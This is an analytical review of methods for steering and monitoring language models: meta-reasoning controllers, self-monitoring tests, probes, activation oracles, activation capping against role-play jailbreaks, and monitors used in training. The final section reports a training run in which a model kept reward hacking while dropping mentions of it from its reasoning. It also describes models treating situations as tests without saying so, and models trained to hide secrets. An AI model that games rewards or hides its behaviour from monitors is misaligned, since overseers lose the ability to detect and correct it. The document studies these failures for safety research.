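MetaCtrl can instruct a reasoner to hurry but can't direct what it looks at next. The controller in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can write any instruction. The same model fills every role, including the worker that solves the problem, so the levels share the same weights but have different prompts.

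The system first rates the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and keeps the four highest. In each of up to 12 rounds, it assesses progress, estimates how much of each demand remains, writes an instruction and has the worker carry it out. It sets the effort for the round by the formula

effort = 0.45 × highest remaining demand + 0.25 × average remaining demand + 0.75 × uncertainty + 0.75 × instability

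Uncertainty and instability range from 0 to 1, and instability reflects signs of loops or contradictions. For example, effort is 3 out of 5 when the highest demand is 4, the average demand is 3, uncertainty is 0.4 and instability is 0.2.

One programming problem required two pieces on a graph to swap places without colliding. The worker wrote a full solution based on a standard algorithm for finding two separate paths. In the fourth round, the progress check found graphs on which the pieces could share part of a path, so the algorithm would fail. Uncertainty rose to 0.8, and the controller sent the worker in another direction, which eventually led to a correct solution. MetaCtrl could not have conveyed that correction with any of its four actions.

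Scoville and colleagues tested Cognitive Demand Steering on six sets of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7% when called directly and 84.2% with the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 55.8% to 79.2%, and GPT-5.4 from 48.9% to 71.8%. But direct calls were a weak baseline. GPT-5.4 solved only 41% of MATH-500 this way, less than half the rate of MetaCtrl's seven-billion-parameter reasoner without its controller. With each model, Cognitive Demand Steering scored about 2 points higher than the strongest baseline, Meta-Reasoner, an earlier controller that can backtrack, restart or add new strategies.

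Demand tracking seems to have contributed little. A version without it, fixed at maximum effort, scored 83.9%, 78.7% and 70.9%, all within a point of the full system's scores. Repeated monitoring can't explain most of Gemini's gain either, because Gemini finished about 96% of problems in a single round. The system makes several model calls per round, but the researchers report no token counts, so more computation or better prompts could explain much of the improvement.

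### A bandit that chooses which experience to use

Meta-Reasoner chooses its strategies with a contextual bandit, a simple learner that picks one of several options and gets feedback only on how well that option worked. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, also used a bandit. Before each task, their controller, OMCE, decides whether to give the model no past experience, records of similar cases, general guidance, or new guidance distilled from those cases. OMCE does not read the model's reasoning.

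OMCE sees nine numbers, which mostly describe how relevant and reliable the stored experience looks. For each option it calculates

score = predicted reward from the nine numbers + bonus for options it has tried less

It chooses the option with the highest score and updates its predictions after the task. This takes no extra call to a language model.

Zhao and colleagues ran a kind of control that the other studies lack, comparing OMCE with a version that chose at random from OMCE's stored experience. With GPT-5.2, the random version scored 4.8 to 11.8 points lower on four tests. The comparison was imperfect because the random version used a fixed copy of the memory, while OMCE's kept changing. Freezing the controller halfway through, while its memory continued to grow, lowered scores by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

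About two-thirds of OMCE's lead over the best outside baseline, a memory system called MemP, remained when a hand-written rule replaced the learned bandit that manages OMCE's memory. Averaged over the four tests, MemP solved 48.8% of tasks at the first attempt, OMCE with the hand-written rule solved 55.4%, and OMCE with the better of its two learned bandits solved 58.8%.

### Is a separate controller necessary?

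The table sets each controller against its most accurate outside baseline, using average scores in per cent.

| Controller | Tested with | Best baseline | Baseline | Controller | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCtrl | 7-billion-parameter reasoner | TH2T | 54.5 | 59.0 | Not matched; MetaCtrl used fewer tokens |
| Meta-R1, larger version | 32-billion-parameter reasoner | Soft Thinking | 89.2 | 89.5 | Not matched by design, but token counts were close |
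| Cognitive Demand Steering | Three commercial models | Meta-Reasoner | 76.1 | 78.4 | Not matched or reported |
| OMCE | GPT-5.2 | MemP | 48.8 | 58.8 | Not matched; MemP used fewer tokens |

S-GRPO, one of Meta-R1's baselines, uses a single model, trained by reinforcement learning to finish its reasoning sooner. With the 14-billion-parameter reasoner, it averaged 84.7% accuracy with 3,194 tokens, while the smaller version of Meta-R1 averaged 85.7% with 3,831, so neither had a clear advantage. MetaCtrl beat TH2T, which also trains the reasoner, but the two methods used different training data. A fairer test would train the reasoner directly with MetaCtrl's reward, problems and training budget.

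The better argument for a separate controller is that people can reuse it, whereas anyone who fine-tunes a reasoner has to repeat the work for the next one. MetaCtrl was trained with one reasoner and then worked with four others, including one from a different model family, without further training. It cut their token use by about half on most tests. Accuracy usually rose a little, but stayed level with a 32-billion-parameter reasoner.

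Separating the controller from the model it directs has not yet given users much control. MetaCtrl users cannot set how much accuracy to trade for speed. Doubling the weight on brevity in training cut tokens on MATH-500 by 55% instead of 42%, but accuracy fell to 82.0%, and each change to the weight requires training a new controller. ACTS accepts a token budget, but the user has to guess how many tokens a problem needs. In Cognitive Demand Steering, a person could rewrite the instructions before the worker receives them, but Scoville and colleagues did not test this.

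### How well models monitor themselves

A separate controller would be less useful if models could already judge their own answers and act on that judgement. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested this in 20 models with 524 questions. On most tasks, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure was

withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

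Each model's score is the percentage of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the percentage of its right answers that it withdrew, so a model that withdrew half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones would score 40 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39 points, and seven other models scored at least 15. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right.

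The most accurate models were often not the best at spotting their mistakes. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for its withdrawal gap, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for the gap. But very accurate models make few errors, which leaves little data for measuring the gap, and it is sensible for them to keep almost all their answers. Gemini 3 Flash was right at least about 97% of the time on three of the five tasks. Cacioli considers its behaviour consistent with monitoring without control, but a model that did not monitor itself at all would behave the same way.

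Another task tested whether models regulate themselves before answering. A model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half, or decline and earn a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as evidence that they monitor themselves without regulating. A simpler explanation is that answering directly scores better whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, and Sonnet was right about nine times in ten. Haiku 4.5 asked for more hints and scored lower.

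Seventeen of the models did show a real failure on six deliberately misleading questions. They got every one wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was right. Cacioli also cites Ackerman (2025), who used two games to test whether models act on their internal confidence and found that their ability to do so was limited and depended on the context.

These tests measure how well a model judges finished answers, and a model that does this well may still be poor at deciding when to stop reasoning. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are a generation older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Results for these newer models would be hard to predict from the existing ones, because on the task designed to measure self-monitoring, the withdrawal gap grew with model size in the GPT-5.4 family, shrank in the Qwen family and stayed level in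 the Gemma family.

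## Reading and adjusting a language model's internal activations

MetaCtrl and the other text-based controllers can react only to what a reasoning model writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic expect written reasoning to become a less reliable signal, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A higher module that reads activations may be able to detect what the text leaves out.

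Changing activations is the most direct way to control a language model, because it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. But it can easily damage the model's other abilities, which depend on the same activations.

### What a probe can tell

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

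probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

With weights w = (2, −1) and an offset b of −0.5, the activation (1, 0.5) gives a sum of 1 and a probability of about 73%.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect six states that they consider metacognitive. These concern whether the model is being evaluated, how capable it is, how risky the task is, how much effort to spend, how expert the audience is, and whether the answer should be strictly factual or exploratory. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, each pair asking the same question with different framing. One prompt might warn that the answer would be scored, while the other presented it as a casual question from a friend.

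The probes' average accuracy rose from 63% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion and nearly 100% at 30 and 235 billion. Guessing would give 50%.

The probes' high accuracy may only reflect the wording of the prompts. In the 30-billion-parameter model, a probe identified the effort state perfectly from the output of the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Li and colleagues also tested the probes on factual questions unlike those used in training, and accuracy averaged 81% across the four Qwen models. But the new prompts used the same framing templates, so a probe that had only learned the wording would have passed this test too. Testing the probes on situations that imply an evaluation or a risk without stating it would give stronger evidence.

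Probes also need labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons could replace probes without extra training. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A model may not use the information a probe detects, even when the probe is very accurate, as the deletion experiments on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed.

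### Models that describe activations in words

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. An Activation Oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works:

1. An investigator runs the target model on a prompt and records some of its activations.
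2. The investigator writes a question for the oracle, such as whether a statement is true, and includes one placeholder for each recorded vector.
3. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle continues processing and writes an answer.

The program first rescales each recorded vector v to the length of the activation h that it will join:

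new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Rescaling a recorded vector (0, 2) to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives the new activation, (3, 9). Rescaling lets one oracle read vectors of very different lengths.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, whose activations it will read. Its training set has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of predicting the words before or after the recorded activations.

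Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier method that used activations did so only 4% of the time. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from models like these, so the results show that it can generalise beyond its training data. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better.

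The oracle's accuracy also depended on which activations it received. It found the secret word more accurately from a single position than from the whole prompt, but did better on another task with a short sequence. An investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't easily tell which to use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the original training data and proposes using better conversations, text written by the target model, and activations from several layers at once.

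*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, which needs no questions or labels for training. It trains two copies of the target model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that omits something important tends to get a lower reward.

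This training does not directly reward each statement for being true, so a false detail could survive if it did not make the reconstruction worse. Even so, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used them when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods.

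According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest regulator adds a fixed vector at every step:

new h = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with a behaviour and α is the strength. Researchers often find v by averaging a model's activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't.

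Conditional activation steering adds the vector only when a reader detects some condition:

new h = h + αv if score(h) > θ, and otherwise h

Activation capping limits how far an activation can go along a direction. With a lower limit τ and a direction v of length 1, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the activation is below the limit, the rule adds just enough of v to reach it. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change.

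The table applies the three rules to activations of two numbers each, using the direction (1, 0), a strength of 1.5 and a lower limit of 2. The condition is that the second number exceeds 2.5.

| Original activation | Adding | Conditional | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (1.8, 3) | (3.3, 3) | (3.3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (4, 1) | (5.5, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

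Adding changes every activation by the same amount, even the last one, which was already far along the direction. Conditional steering does not change the last two because the reader detects nothing in them. Capping makes only the small correction that the second activation needs.

In conditional steering, one component reads a model's activations and another acts on the result. Lee and colleagues at IBM introduced the method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Adding a "refusal" direction to the activations for every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lee and colleagues added it only when the activations resembled those for a chosen category of prompt, such as harmful requests. The models then refused far more harmful requests and still answered most harmless ones.

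The side effects then depend on the reader's false alarms, which matter most when the condition is rare. Suppose a reader detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,998. About 96% of the requests that triggered the steering would be harmless.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

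In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used capping to keep models in their usual role as helpful assistants. They had each model answer 240 questions in its normal role and while playing 275 characters, including analysts, ghosts and pirates. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation in its normal role minus its average activation when fully in character. A high position on the axis therefore means the model is behaving much as it normally does.

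Models stayed near their usual position during conversations about coding and writing. They moved away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. When Lu and colleagues prompted models to play a character and then asked a harmful question, models further from their usual position were more likely to give a harmful answer (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

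The axis is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of harm. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers tried setting the limit at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the positions they had recorded, and chose the 25th. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best results came from capping eight of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

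Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. It did not lower scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised them. The comparison measures both parts of controllability, which few studies of two-level systems do.

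The remaining risk was large. Without steering, prompts of this kind had produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time in the three models that Lu and colleagues studied. A 60% reduction would leave rates of about 26% to 35%, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the limit based on results from these same tests, so the trade-off would probably be a little worse on new ones.

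The four ability tests also don't measure how well a model writes in the voice of a character or another author, which is the ability capping seems most likely to harm. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among those that moved models away from the Assistant end of the axis. A limit that prevents a model from playing a violent extremist might also make it worse at writing a convincing villain for a novel.

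A limit can also fail under new conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured Qwen 3 32B's usual position on the English axis when the model worked in other languages, and found that the limits Lu and colleagues had set for it using English text did not transfer. In a language where the usual position is below the limit, capping would alter the model's ordinary behaviour even when nothing had gone wrong. If the limit were too low for a language, capping would seldom take effect.

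### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

People can also change a model's behavior by asking it to behave differently. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared this with adjusting activations in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses the Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. Each test gave the model an ordinary instruction and a concept to include in its answer. A language model then graded the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

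The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero for any grade scores zero. A method therefore could not score well by forcing the concept into every sentence if that ruined the text.

Prompting did best overall, followed by fine-tuning, and most methods that changed activations were well behind. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would provide precise controls, were not competitive. Activation-based methods did better at detecting concepts, where simple directions found by subtracting averages were among the best methods.

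Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. In *HyperSteer* (2025), Sun, Baskaran and colleagues trained a second network to read a description of the desired change and produce a steering vector. It outperformed earlier activation-steering methods and roughly matched prompting. This second network is a higher module in a fuller sense than a fixed vector, since it computes a new intervention for each request. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, which reduces the computation needed for steering but does not show that steering beats prompting.

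AxBench measures how well a method introduces a concept when nothing in the prompt opposes it. The prompts in Lu and colleagues' tests contained instructions that worked against the developers' aims, and a developer's written instruction would have to compete with them. Capping acts on the activations whatever the prompt says, so the AxBench ranking may not hold for resisting harmful instructions. Lu and colleagues' tests don't settle this, because they compared capped models with unsteered ones, not with models given a protective prompt.

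### Steering six states at once

Li and colleagues also tested whether the six directions that their probes had found work in combination. They first steered one state at a time, using the simple rule with α set to −1, 0 or 1, and then added all six directions together. They scored every answer on each state, such as how formal or concise it was.

The table shows the results. A state counts as responding alone if its score differed by at least 0.10 between α = −1 and α = 1, in either direction. In the joint test, any change in the predicted direction counts.

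| Model | Average probe accuracy (%) | States that responded alone | States that moved as predicted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 63 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 85 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 100 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 100 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 109 billion | 74 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Li and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that larger models have several independent states that can be controlled in parallel. Their joint test used only 16 questions and counted a change of any size. If each of the six scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five would move as predicted in about 11% of tests, and at least four in about 34%.

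The joint test gives another reason to doubt that the six states can be controlled independently. In the 235-billion-parameter model, the score for audience expertise rose by 0.85, the largest change for any state in any model. But when Li and colleagues had steered audience expertise alone, its score had hardly changed, even though probes could read it almost perfectly. The rise in the joint test therefore probably came from steering along the other directions or from chance, although the two tests used different questions and are not exactly comparable.

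The directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.06 in every model. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the states are independent, but most pairs of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular. Two perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour, because later layers combine them.

Some results for single states are more encouraging. Steering the 30-billion-parameter model towards less effort shortened its answers to school mathematics problems by 28%, while accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, steering towards greater self-assessed capability raised accuracy from 25% to 44%.

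All four accuracy figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 16: 13, 14, 4 and 7. If these tests also used 16 questions, the first gain was one extra correct answer and the second was three. The 25% is also surprisingly low, since models of that size normally solve most problems of this kind. Another part of the set-up, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the model's score, and steering may have helped with that instead of improving its reasoning.

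The labels on the controls could also mislead users. In the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models, steering towards "being evaluated" made the answers less formal, although Li and colleagues had predicted it would make them more formal. They scored the answers with another language model, and note that human judgements or objective measures would give firmer evidence.

### When a monitor's verdict becomes a training signal

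The readers described so far observe a model or trigger a change while it runs. A developer could also use a reader in training, by penalising the model whenever the reader detects something undesirable. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty, so the model may stop doing the undesirable thing, or it may continue without producing the signs that the reader detects. The penalty falls in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which has happened.

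Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a measured example involving written reasoning. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns reward without properly doing the task. In the passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report, Google gives these results:

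- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who relied on the reasoning to count hacks could be badly misled. As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 hacks at first and their number rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall from 89 to 80. The developer would see about 10% fewer hacks, although the total had risen by 26%.

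Something other than the penalty might have made the model discuss hacking less openly during training, so Google looked at a comparable run in which the part of training that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. Both runs were small, and the size of the effect could differ in a larger model or with a weaker penalty.

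The experiment concerned written reasoning, but the argument also applies to methods that read activations, because training changes activations as well as words. The self-prediction experiments of Premakumar and colleagues had already raised the possibility that a network could satisfy an objective about its activations by changing the activations themselves. A probe's direction is fixed when its training ends. If the model is then trained against that probe, the probe may become less accurate while the property it was trained to detect remains in the model. How quickly this happens would depend on the method and on how strongly training penalised its detections.

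Shone and Dunlap found a related problem with "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. The models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, but most of the methods they tested appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that, for this reason, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping a monitor out of training preserves its value as an independent check, but developers then can't use its verdicts directly to train away the behaviour it flags. They have to find out what caused the behaviour and change that, which is slower. Lindsey says this kind of investigation is one of the main tasks of Anthropic's interpretability team, along with monitoring for problems that models do not put into words.
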